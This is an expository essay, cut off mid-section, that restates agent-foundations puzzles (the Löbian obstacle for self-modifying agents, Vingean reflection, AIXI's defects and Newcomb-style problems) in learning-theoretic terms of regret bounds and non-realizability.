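# From proofs to regret bounds: learning-theoretic restatements of the Löbian obstacle, Vingean reflection and Newcomb's problem

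## Proofs about agents and guarantees about learners

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that uses mathematics to study idealised agents, usually before anyone can build them. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did much of the early work, and its researchers mainly considered machines able to rewrite themselves or build better machines. Before doing so, such a machine would need good grounds for thinking the new version safe, even though it could not out-think that version. Because others might read or simulate its program, it would also have to act sensibly when somebody had already predicted its choice. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted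 that the player would leave a second, smaller prize untouched.

MIRI's researchers first posed these problems in mathematical logic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on successors, meaning agents that another agent builds or turns itself into. They developed their draft on "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents much like themselves, at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, according to Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) set out the wider programme, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced their paper on reasoning about smarter successors.

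In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy published a research agenda that restated the questions in terms of learning theory, which studies how well an algorithm can do when it starts with little information. She and Alex Appel then developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning from hypotheses that describe the world only in part, and Kosoy later wrote a master's thesis on regret in one such setting. Work on tiling has also moved away from logic. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility without searching for proofs.

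### An agent that acts on proofs

A formal theory is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving sentences mechanically. The usual example is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers. T ⊢ φ means that the sentence φ has a proof in the theory T. A proof is a finite string of symbols that a program can check, and arithmetic can encode strings and programs as numbers. So the claim "φ has a proof in T" is a sentence in the language of T, written □φ. T ⊢ φ is a statement about T, made from outside it, while □φ is a sentence in T's own language that T may or may not prove.

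Now take an agent whose goal G is a sentence such as "the valve never opens while the tank is full". It has several possible actions and one harmless default. For each action *a* it searches for a proof of "if I do *a*, then G":

$$T \vdash (a \rightarrow G)$$

If the agent finds a proof that *a* secures the goal, it does *a*. If the search runs out of time, it falls back on the default. Suppose the action is to hand the valve over to a small program, a forty-row table of what to do at each pressure reading. The agent can go through the rows one by one, find that none of them opens the valve on a full tank, and turn that check into a proof. This reasoning uses no probabilities. If the axioms are true, every action the agent takes based on a proof secures the goal, including the first. The drawback is that the agent won't take an action without a proof, even if any engineer would consider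 the action obviously fine.

The difficulty comes when the new program is itself a proof-searching agent, and so too large to check row by row. The first agent then knows only that its successor will act after finding a proof that the action serves G. To trust the successor, it must step from "φ is provable" (□φ) to φ, and by Löb's theorem a consistent theory cannot prove this step in general for its own proofs. Soares and Fallenstein knew that practical agents would not reason by formal proof alone. They started with logic because people already rely on formal verification where they want extreme reliability, as in autopilot software, and because some of the same obstacles carry over to early systems of probabilistic logic.

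### An agent that learns

Learning theory starts from interaction. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. An environment μ is a rule giving the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions and observations. A policy π is a rule giving the agent's action after any history. Together they generate a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the value of the policy in that environment is the expected discounted sum:

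$$V_\gamma(\mu,\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes each step count a little less than the step before. The factor 1 − γ in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.999, the agent gives most weight to roughly the next thousand steps. The agent becomes more patient as γ approaches 1.

Regret is the value an agent loses by not knowing from the start which environment it is in:

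$$R_\gamma(\mu,\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_\gamma(\mu,\pi') - V_\gamma(\mu,\pi)$$

A two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines, illustrates the idea. One arm pays a coin 60% of the time and the other 40%, but the player does not know which is which. Over 1,000 rounds, ignoring discounting, a player who knew the better arm would expect 600 coins. A player who does not know might pull each arm 50 times and then stay with whichever paid more. The 50 pulls on the worse arm lose an average of 50 × 0.2 = 10 coins. There is also about a 2% chance that the worse arm pays more in the trial, which would lose 180 coins over the other 900 rounds, so this adds about 4 to the expected loss. The regret is therefore about 14 coins, or 0.014 a round. With 10,000 rounds and 100 trial pulls of each arm, the total regret rises to about 24 coins but the loss per round falls to 0.0024. A player who picks an arm at random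 and never tries the other loses 0.1 a round on average, however long the game lasts, so only the first player learns.

A regret bound is a theorem that caps this loss. A set H of environments is a learnable class if one algorithm, told the discount factor but not the environment, has vanishing regret on every member:

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1} R_\gamma(\mu,\pi_\gamma) = 0 \quad\text{for every } \mu \in H$$

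The definition takes the limit over increasingly patient agents and judges each on its whole life. A fixed number of wasted early steps matters less and less as γ approaches 1, so it does not affect the limit. Waste that grows in proportion to the agent's patience does affect it. For example, an agent that wastes the first thousand steps when γ = 0.999, the first million when γ = 0.999999 and so on loses the same large share of its value every time. That agent could still satisfy a guarantee about the distant future alone, provided it did well in the end. The definition also requires the agent to do well in every member of H, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent aims to do well on average over H, weighting each environment by its prior probability. Kosoy's 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, argues for the stronger requirement on the ground that people live in one universe, and a good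 average over many imagined universes does not explain why an agent should do well in that one.

Some classes of environments are not learnable, usually because they contain a trap, an action that causes an irreversible loss of long-term value. Suppose that in environment 1, pressing button A gives reward 1 forever and pressing button B gives reward 0 forever, while in environment 2 the buttons are swapped. An agent that presses A with probability *p* has regret 1 − *p* in environment 1 and *p* in environment 2. At least one of these is one half or more, however patient the agent is. If instead a fair coin inside a single environment decides which button is good, even a policy that knows the environment expects only one half, so the regret is zero. Whether a trap prevents learning therefore depends on which uncertainty is treated as the agent's ignorance and which as chance in the environment.

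One can object that neither two-button world is absurd, so a theory shouldn't have to exclude one of them to obtain a regret bound. On this view the agent should maximise expected utility with a sensible prior and accept that it may be unlucky. But it is hard to say which priors are sensible. A Bayesian agent that gives some credence to the hypothesis that raising its left arm brings permanent ruin may never raise it, and so never learn that the hypothesis is false. Assuming that there are no traps is unrealistic, since some actions, such as jumping off a cliff, are irreversible. If traps are allowed, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is computationally intractable (NP-hard), and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that this holds with only a few deterministic hypotheses.

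Learnability also doesn't guarantee fast learning. The same overview describes a game in which the agent must type a password digit by digit, and a wrong entry sends it back to the beginning. The rules are short, no mistake is irreversible, and the agent can always start over soon. But if the password has 20 binary digits and is checked only after the last one, the agent needs about half a million attempts on average.

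The other obstacle is non-realizability, where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose a forecaster spreads its belief evenly over 1,000 hypotheses, one of which is true. Its mixed forecast always gives the actual course of events at least a thousandth of the probability that the true hypothesis gives it, so its total excess surprise over all time is at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. If the true hypothesis is not on the list, its weight is zero and the bound becomes infinite. The forecaster may still do well, but this argument no longer shows that it will.

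### AIXI and the four defects

Both of these obstacles afflict AIXI, the model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 and that Kosoy took as her starting point. AIXI gives a positive weight *wᵢ* to every environment μᵢ whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with more weight for simpler environments, and it follows the policy with the highest weighted value:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i w_i\, V(\mu_i,\pi)$$

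As observations arrive, Bayes' rule shifts the weights towards the environments that predicted them. AIXI's one-line definition combines Occam's razor, learning from evidence and planning. No computer can run AIXI, so it serves as a theoretical benchmark, and in 2018 Kosoy listed four flaws in it as a benchmark.

Traps come first on her list. AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, but the class of all computable environments contains pairs like the two-button worlds, so no agent has vanishing regret in every environment in the class. AIXI is therefore guaranteed to do well on average over its prior, but not in any particular environment.

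She next objects to the assumed boundary between agent and world, which she calls Cartesian duality. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to alter the player. But someone can break into a robot's computer and change its software. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, find the same assumption in traditional models of rational action generally, where the agent acts on the world from outside and never has to reason about its own parts.

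The obvious repair is to let one universal distribution predict the agent's actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter examined this "joint AIXI" and found that it can fail in a very simple world where each observation copies the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never settles into confidence that the copying will continue. A standard rescaling of the probabilities removes the failure for deterministic environments. The bad sequences are also chosen to defeat the predictor, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever produce one.

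Irreflexivity, the third defect, is non-realizability caused by the agent itself. A program can approximate each of AIXI's hypotheses from below, but it cannot approximate AIXI that way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment therefore lies outside the first one's hypothesis class. Shrinking the agent to a realistic size does not help, because an agent can work only with hypotheses simpler than itself, and the universe that contains it is more complex. MIRI researchers proposed one solution, "reflective oracles", which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about the behaviour of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. An AIXI with such an oracle belongs to its own hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter think the approach is underrated, though they concede that it still describes an agent with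 unlimited computing power. Kosoy objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that many different reflective oracles exist and every agent in the world must use the same one, which amounts to assuming that somebody coordinated their designs in advance.

The last problems are the decision-theoretic paradoxes. AIXI appears to count only the physical effects of its actions, and an agent that does this takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and ends up poorer. Kosoy doubted from the start that this was a separate defect, since a learning agent has to discover what its actions lead to and may discover that taking one box goes with finding the million. Her 2023 list of key problems has no entry for decision theory. The entry on the boundary also changed and now concerns simplicity. AIXI prefers hypotheses that are short when written in terms of its own inputs and outputs, whereas physics is simple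 in terms of particles and fields but very complicated as a description of what one observer sees.

MIRI's logicians had met relatives of all four.

| Defect in Kosoy's 2018 list | Nearest problem in MIRI's earlier work | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Traps | Trusting a successor; the Löbian obstacle | A mistaken self-modification may be impossible to reverse |
| Assumed boundary | Naturalized induction: how an agent learns about a world that contains and computes it | The agent is part of what it studies |
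| Irreflexivity | Vingean reflection: reasoning about an agent too clever to predict | The object exceeds the reasoner's capacity to model it |
| Decision-theoretic paradoxes | Counterfactuals: what "would happen" if an agent did what it will not do | Someone else's behaviour depends on the agent's choice without being caused by it |

The match is loosest in the row on traps. Soares and Fallenstein wanted something close to formal verification before a machine changed itself, because the stakes were so high, whereas Kosoy treats a bad self-modification as one irreversible act among many. The Löbian obstacle could be paired with irreflexivity almost as well, since it too arises when an agent reasons about another that is its equal. Logical uncertainty, one of MIRI's main topics, has no row. It concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted,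 and it comes closest to limited computing power, the first problem on Kosoy's 2023 list.

For each restatement, we can ask how much of the original puzzle's difficulty it keeps, what it drops, and whether it makes the problem more tractable, so that somebody could prove a theorem or write an algorithm where there had only been an obstacle. A proof covers the next action, while a regret bound covers a long run of actions and tolerates some bad ones, so the translation can lose exactly the assurance that the logicians wanted.

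## The Löbian obstacle: proving that a successor is safe

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft considers the case where the proof-searching agent can build a successor with the same goal G, theory T and rule for acting. This looks like the easiest kind of successor to approve, because if the original is safe, a copy ought to be safe too. The copy should then be able to approve a further copy, and so on.

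A successor is worth building largely because it will have more time, more memory or better search methods. The original agent therefore cannot know which proofs the successor will find, and has to approve the successor's actions in general, without listing them.

### Where the argument breaks

Let *b* stand for any action the successor might take. The original would like to reason as follows:

1. T ⊢ if I build the successor and it does *b*, then □(*b* → G). This follows from reading the successor's program, which does *b* only after finding a proof in T that *b* achieves G.
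2. T ⊢ □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G). If T proves that *b* achieves the goal, then *b* does achieve it.
3. T ⊢ if I build the successor and it does *b*, then G.

Together with a check that the default is harmless, line 3 would give the original the proof it needs. Line 1 is routine and line 3 follows from the other two. The trouble is line 2, which has the form □φ → φ, with "*b* → G" in place of φ. Most mathematicians accept every such sentence about Peano Arithmetic, because they think its axioms are true. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, limits which of them T itself can prove:

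$$\text{If } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

T therefore proves line 2 only for actions *b* that it already proves to be good. The original could search for each of these proofs itself, but it would then be doing the successor's reasoning in advance. Adding □φ → φ to T as an axiom for every φ doesn't solve the problem. The enlarged theory would need to contain this principle for its own proofs, and taking φ to be "0 = 1" would then give a proof of 0 = 1.

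The short proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability. If T proves A, then T proves □A. T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B. T also proves □A → □□A, meaning that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable. For any φ, a standard construction also gives a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

1. T ⊢ L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
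2. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)), because T proves line 1.
3. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), carrying provability through both implications.
4. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by the third fact.
5. T ⊢ □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. T ⊢ □L → φ, from line 5 and the supposition.
7. T ⊢ L, because line 6 is just what L asserts.
8. T ⊢ □L, because T proves L.
9. T ⊢ φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The supposition enters only at line 6, and everything else holds in any ordinary theory of arithmetic. Putting a limit on the length of proofs does not remove the difficulty, since a version of the theorem holds for bounded proof searches as well. (In other settings the theorem is useful: it lets programs that read each other's code prove their way to cooperation.)

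Löb's theorem limits what the agent can prove about its successor; it doesn't show that the successor is dangerous. A human engineer who believes T's axioms can conclude that the successor will be safe by reasoning in a stronger theory than T. The agent, reasoning inside T, can't in general make the last step, from "T proves this action is safe" to "this action is safe". A regret theorem doesn't need this step, because a mathematician proves it by reasoning about the agent from outside.

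### Ways round it, and what they cost

One way of loosening the standard for approval fails because it approves every action. Suppose the agent calls an action acceptable if it is safe, or if T proves that it is acceptable. This definition is meant to let the agent rely on its successor's proofs while still requiring a proof of safety at some depth. But T immediately proves that any provably acceptable action is acceptable, so by Löb's theorem T proves that every action is acceptable. Every action is then acceptable by definition, including opening the valve on a full tank.

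A sounder method is to let each agent use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be Peano Arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ add the same principle about T₁. An agent using T₅ can then carry out line 2 for a successor using T₄, which can approve one using T₃, and so on until the fifth successor, which uses T₀. Starting with a higher theory only delays the end. An agent could begin with a theory that contains all the finite ones, but its successor would have to use some particular Tₙ, which allows only n more successors. Continuing the sequence of theories through the infinite ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers, doesn't help either, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

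The descent also reduces mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones after each cut, and every way of cutting eventually kills it. Peano Arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any given height, but only the stronger T₁ can prove it for all heights at once. So a successor that reasons in Peano Arithmetic cannot settle a question that its parent could, even if it runs on a much faster computer.

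An infinite sequence of equally strong theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each containing the principle that whatever the next one proves is true, is inconsistent in its plain version. T₀ can prove that any of its own proofs becomes a proof in T₁ if one adds 1 to every index in it. It then follows in T₀ that whatever T₀ proves is true, so T₀ is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked the shift by making the principle in Tₙ apply only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. Every Tₙ can check whether this holds for any particular *n*, since the check is finite, but none can prove that it holds for all *n*, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent. The argument about adding 1 therefore no longer works. If T₀ did contain a contradiction, one could trace it up the chain and end with a proof, in a modest extension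 of Peano Arithmetic, that ZF is consistent. If ZF is consistent, no such proof exists, so T₀ is consistent too.

The chain thus allows an unlimited line of successors that never reason in anything weaker than Peano Arithmetic. However, T₀ proves that it would be inconsistent if every check succeeded, and from this it proves that some check fails, which amounts to proving that set theory is inconsistent. An agent built on T₀ would therefore hold a false belief about mathematics.

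Parametric polymorphism, their other construction, uses a single theory throughout. It adds to the language a number κ and says nothing about how large κ is. The new axiom, for every sentence φ, is

$$\kappa > 0 \rightarrow \left(\Box_{T_\kappa}\varphi(\kappa) \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa-1)\right)$$

where the box now refers to proofs in the new theory T_κ. If T_κ proves something about κ, then the same thing is true of κ − 1. To see that this is consistent, take κ to be 0, which makes the axiom trivially true. If the theory is true with κ = 5, then everything it proves is true with κ = 5, and that is exactly what the axiom requires when κ = 6. By induction, the theory is true for every value of κ.

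The agent now approves an action if T_κ proves that the action keeps the tank safe for the next κ steps. Suppose building the successor takes one step. The successor acts only on proofs that the tank will be safe for κ steps from then on. The axiom lets the original conclude that the tank will be safe for κ − 1 of those steps. Adding the building step gives the κ steps that the original had to prove safe, so it approves the successor by the same rule that the successor will use.

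The drawback of this approach is that the agent can prove only that the tank will stay safe for κ steps, and it can't find out whether κ is a billion or zero. People reasoning outside the theory can take κ to be as large as they like and infer that the whole line of successors is safe. It is also hard to say what it would mean for an agent to believe T_κ about the world.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

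In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz (2013) tried to weaken the self-knowledge instead. They proved that there is a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P itself, such that whenever the probability of φ lies strictly between two fractions *a* and *b*, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

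The strict inequalities avoid paradox by leaving P slightly unsure of its own exact values. Take the sentence "my probability is below 0.6". If its probability were below 0.6, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to the sentence, which is a contradiction. If its probability were above 0.6, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so probability 0 to the sentence, which is also a contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.6, and P is then uncertain whether it is below 0.6.

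Stuart Armstrong then asked whether Löb's theorem survives in this setting. Demski and colleagues credit him with observing that it does not, and add that he did not prove a positive tiling result. Suppose "T proves L" in the proof above is replaced with "L has probability at least 0.99". Line 4 used the fact that whatever is provable is provably provable, and the probabilistic counterpart of that fact is weaker. If L has probability at least 0.99, the agent can be certain only that L's probability is above 0.989, or 0.9899, or any other number below 0.99. The later lines need the agent to be certain that it is at least 0.99.

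Löb's theorem, carried over to probabilities, also has a direct counterexample. Let F be a contradiction. A theory T that includes the basic laws of probability can prove that F has probability below 0.99. It can therefore prove "if F has probability at least 0.99, then F", since the condition is false. The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would then give a proof of F, but T refutes F. In ordinary logic, the same argument would require T to prove that F has no proof, which amounts to proving T's own consistency.

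An agent of this sort could trust its successor's near-certainties to within any small margin. If each generation lost 1%, the assurance would fall to about 37% after a hundred generations (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). But if an agent allowed a loss of 1% in the first generation and half as much in each generation after that, the total loss would be at most 2%, however many generations followed.

The main drawback is that P is not computable. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced the result, said that the obstacle was not yet resolved, and that resolving it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

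### The button nobody presses

All of these constructions try to give an agent more trust in its own reasoning. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that an agent can trust its reasoning too much, using an example he called the procrastination paradox.

An agent wants somebody to press a button at some time, no matter when. At each step it looks for a proof that it or a successor will press the button later. If it finds one, it leaves the button alone, because the goal is already secure. Otherwise, it presses the button.

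Suppose that the agent's theory includes the principle that whatever the theory proves is true. On Monday the agent reasons about Tuesday. Either it will press the button on Tuesday, or it will hold back because it has a proof that the button gets pressed after Tuesday. In the second case, the principle implies that the button does get pressed after Tuesday. Either way the button gets pressed after Monday, so the agent does not press it on Monday. On Tuesday it reasons in the same way about Wednesday. It therefore never presses the button, although every day it has a proof that the button will be pressed.

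A theory with that principle is inconsistent, but the guarded chain is consistent and gives the same result. Monday's agent uses T₀ and Tuesday's uses T₁. T₀ can prove that 0 does not encode a contradiction in ZF, so it accepts T₁'s proofs, and the Monday argument still works. T₁ accepts T₂'s proofs in the same way, and so on forever. Each theory proves the false statement that a press is coming.

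Probabilistic reflection fails as well. Suppose the agent holds back whenever it gives a probability of at least 0.99 to a later press, and presses the button otherwise. If this probability were below 0.99 today, it would also be below 0.99 tomorrow, because a press after tomorrow is also a press after today. By the reflection principle, P would assign probability 1 to tomorrow's probability being below 0.99, and therefore to the agent pressing the button tomorrow. But then today's probability of a later press would be 1, a contradiction. The same argument applies on any day, so the agent never presses the button.

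An agent using ordinary Peano Arithmetic correctly presses the button on Monday. Under the agent's rule, a later press can happen only if the theory fails to prove some statement. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a proof that a press is coming would also prove that the theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the agent finds no such proof and doesn't wait. With the descending theories, the press is only delayed. The agent using T₅ leaves the button to the one using T₄, and so on down to the agent using T₀, which presses it. An agent using T_κ presses at once, provided that it holds back only for proofs that don't mention κ.

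The agent thus presses the button because of the same distrust that stops it from approving a copy of itself. The danger depends on the kind of goal. If a promise that the valve will never open on a full tank is false, it fails at some particular moment. But agents can put off pressing a button forever, and at no particular moment does this show that the promise that somebody will eventually press it is false, so an error in that promise can pass down an endless line of agents.

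### Did anyone need formal proof?

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who worked on related problems, doubted that the obstacle mattered for real machines and debated the question online with MIRI's Benja Fallenstein. Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own and one another's behaviour fairly well without running into Löb's theorem. Programmers also verify large programs, and a machine that designs its own successor can choose a design that is easy to check. His proposed method was to divide all the situations the machine could be in into a finite number of groups and list every move between groups that might be possible, erring on the side of including too many. Checking the resulting finite diagram is mechanical, and if no path in it leads to harm, the real program does no harm either.

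Fallenstein replied that such tools work by following a program's exact behaviour, which will not be possible for distant descendants. The first machine builds a second, and so on, until the 999,999th builds the millionth on principles that nobody alive at the start understands. At the start, the only available argument is the general one that the millionth machine is safe because its maker builds only safe machines, and that the maker is safe for the same reason. Steinhardt had proposed that a machine should accept only changes that come with a proof of safety. Fallenstein noted that this already relies on such an argument, since it assumes that what the machine proves is true. If human designers may reason this way about the first machine, the first machine needs to be able to reason this way about the second.

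They also disagreed about how much confidence is enough. Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to make itself superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary careful reasoning avoids the Löbian obstacle, but thought it would not make each change safe enough. If one change in a million were harmful, a billion changes would include about a thousand harmful ones. Keeping the overall chance of a mistake near 1% would require an error rate of about one in a hundred billion changes. Fallenstein knew of no way to reach such confidence for most of the changes except formally verified proof. Fallenstein summarized Steinhardt's position as the view that some form of reasoning probably exists that resembles human reasoning, does not fall under Löb's theorem, and is still safe enough. Steinhardt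 broadly accepted this summary.

The arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody can undo them. A machine that kept its old version, monitored the new one and switched back if something looked wrong could tolerate a much higher rate of error. Proof is also limited, because it shows only that an action achieves G as the programmers wrote it. If they left something out, every generation will inherit the omission.

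Another participant in the discussion considered a small case. A robot arm in a box bakes cakes, and a safety module vetoes any plan that has a non-negligible chance of pressing a red button that would kill a puppy. The robot may also rewrite its own code if the module approves the change. The participant asked whether the module would really block the replacement of a slow sorting routine with a faster one. It would not need to, because it is an ordinary theorem that the two routines give the same output for every input, so the module can prove that the change does not affect which plans it vetoes. The obstacle appears only when the robot wants to replace the module itself with a better one, which will approve plans that the old module could not evaluate. How much the obstacle matters in practice depends on how often a self-improving machine needs such changes.

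Opinion outside the exchange was also divided. A respondent in a document from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy doubted that the obstacle was important, but thought that anyone who found the answer obvious had probably not engaged seriously with the case for its importance. Proof has historically been a powerful tool, the case goes, and nobody knows what reliable reasoning machines will look like. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a later essay, questions whether the problem is genuine and suggests that an agent could hold a belief, outside its formal system, about how the system's sentences correspond to the world. A commenter objected that the original proofs apply equally to such an agent unless the belief somehow changes the rule by which it acts. In response to *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with research on tiling, another commenter proposed keeping the top level of the learning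 algorithm fixed and letting only the levels beneath it grow more capable. The machine would then never have to approve a replacement for the part that judges changes. This rules out unlimited self-improvement but may make it easier to argue that the machine is safe.

### What the old programme asked of a solution

These constructions and their failures made the requirements fairly clear. Each successor must be able to reason at least as strongly as its parent, for any number of generations, which rules out the descending theories. The agent must also accept enough of its successors' reasoning to let them act, but not so much that it procrastinates, with each generation leaving the work to the next.

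The logical methods made the least progress on the remaining requirement, which is handling uncertain environments. The valve agent's pressure sensor may fail, and no theory proves that it won't, so the agent will take its default action for ever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their formalism to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. The abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls the extension to environments involving chance, where the agent has to maximise expected utility, "very crude".

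An agent that reasons with probabilities has to judge whether its successor's estimates are good, including the successor's estimates of what its own successors will do. The same problem arises in the tiling results for expected-utility agents that Demski and colleagues sketched in 2025. Their proofs involve expectations about expectations. To handle these, they point to the 2013 probabilistic system, which they acknowledge can't be computed in practice.

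## Reasoning about a smarter successor: from Vingean reflection to non-realizability

The Löbian obstacle arises even when a parent builds an exact copy of itself. If the successor is smarter, the parent also can't work out beforehand what it will do, and this difficulty doesn't depend on formal logic.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent building a smarter successor has to approve the design without computing all of the successor's actions in advance. If the agent could work out what the successor would do in every situation, the successor would not really be smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this constraint the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer and mathematician who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict smarter-than-human machines. Vingean reflection is reasoning that respects the principle.

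People already reason like this. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an encyclopedia-style article, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves or Kasparov's replies, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and inferred that it would try to win and be good at it. They could still predict some individual moves, such as a checkmate on the next turn, because the principle only rules out predicting every move. The principle also applies to an agent's own future. A chess program that can reflect on itself has to decide whether to think for another minute without knowing what it will think, and should continue only if it expects the extra thinking to be aimed at winning.

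### Seeing more and thinking better

In their 2015 report for MIRI, Fallenstein and Soares argued that expected-utility maximisation, the standard model of a rational agent, violates the Vingean principle, and that theorists should work with models that respect it. To find the expected utility of building a successor, an expected-utility maximiser works out what the successor will do in each situation it may meet and weights the outcomes by their probabilities. Backward induction does this by starting from the last decision and working back to the first. If the successor will make ten decisions with 20 options each, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible sequences of actions. Once the parent has finished the calculation, it knows the best sequence and could carry it out itself.

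Expected-utility theory copes well with a successor that merely sees more. Suppose a safe has two buttons, a fair coin has decided which one opens it, and the successor has a camera that identifies the right button 90% of the time. The parent has a 50% chance of opening the safe by itself and a 90% chance if it leaves the job to the successor, although it does not know which button the successor will press. More generally, let the successor share the parent's beliefs and its utility function U, and let it make an observation *o* before choosing an action *b*. Then

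$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\max_b \mathbb{E}[U(b)\mid o]\right] \;\ge\; \max_b \mathbb{E}[U(b)]$$

The left side is what the parent expects if the successor chooses, and the right side is what the parent expects if it chooses now. The successor could always ignore what it saw, so on average it does at least as well as the parent would.

Standard probability theory cannot represent the benefit of a successor that reasons better than its parent. Suppose a different safe has a 600-digit number N printed on the door, N is the product of two primes, and entering either prime opens the safe. A camera is useless here because N already determines the primes. The theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so a parent that fits the theory already knows both primes and gains nothing from a successor with a better factoring method. A real parent does not know the primes and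 might reasonably think that the successor has a 95% chance of finding one, but the theory does not allow that estimate, because the answer follows from facts the parent already has.

MIRI's researchers responded with a rule that, as Arbital puts it, a parent should talk about its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, the logical phrases "for every" and "there is". The parent doesn't try to prove that the successor will enter some particular number. It proves

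$$\forall b\,\left(\text{the successor enters } b \rightarrow \text{the safe opens}\right)$$

Suppose the successor's program enters a number only after checking that the number divides N and is neither 1 nor N. One short proof then covers every number the successor could enter, including primes that the parent could never have found, because any number it enters must have passed the check. If the check is itself a proof in the parent's theory, as it was for the valve agents, the Löbian obstacle returns.

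The formula also holds for a program that never enters anything. A parent that wants the safe open by Friday also needs to prove that the successor enters some *b* before then. This is harder, because it depends on how well the factoring method works.

### Too large to be a hypothesis

Kosoy reaches a similar limit by considering how much a learning agent can compute. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that, to act nearly optimally under its prior, an agent typically has to be able to find a good policy for each hypothesis in it, since it may come to be almost sure of that one. This usually requires the agent to be able to simulate every hypothesis. Suppose an agent performs 10¹⁵ operations per step and weighs 1,000 hypotheses, which leaves at most 10¹² operations for each. Simulating an exact copy of itself would take 10¹⁵ operations, a thousand times more than that, and a smarter successor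 would usually take even more.

In this version the successor is no longer a special case. Non-realizability covers any part of the world that is too complex for the agent to model, whether or not the agent made it, and a rival machine, a human user or a stock market can be just as far beyond the agent's hypotheses. This is more general than the Vingean problem, but it leaves out the parent's main advantage, which is that it chooses the successor's design and can read its program.

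An agent whose prior leaves out the truth can become confident in a false hypothesis and lose by acting on it. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 75% of the time or 25% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about ten, so the agent gives odds of roughly 59,000 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. As the tosses continue, the agent keeps switching between the two hypotheses forever. While it is confident in the 75% hypothesis, it would stake two dollars to win one on heads. It expects to gain 25 cents per bet on average, but it loses 50 cents on average.

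*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that learning theorists have a well-developed theory of non-realizable prediction but know much less about the non-realizable case in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. A forecaster can check how well each of its hypotheses would have predicted the same data, whereas an agent sees only what followed from the actions it took.

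### The grain of truth

Game theorists had already met a form of the problem that they could not simply assume away. When two players learn about each other, each is part of the other's environment. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation finishes. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked whether there is a reasonably rich class of strategies in which such players have consistent beliefs about one another.

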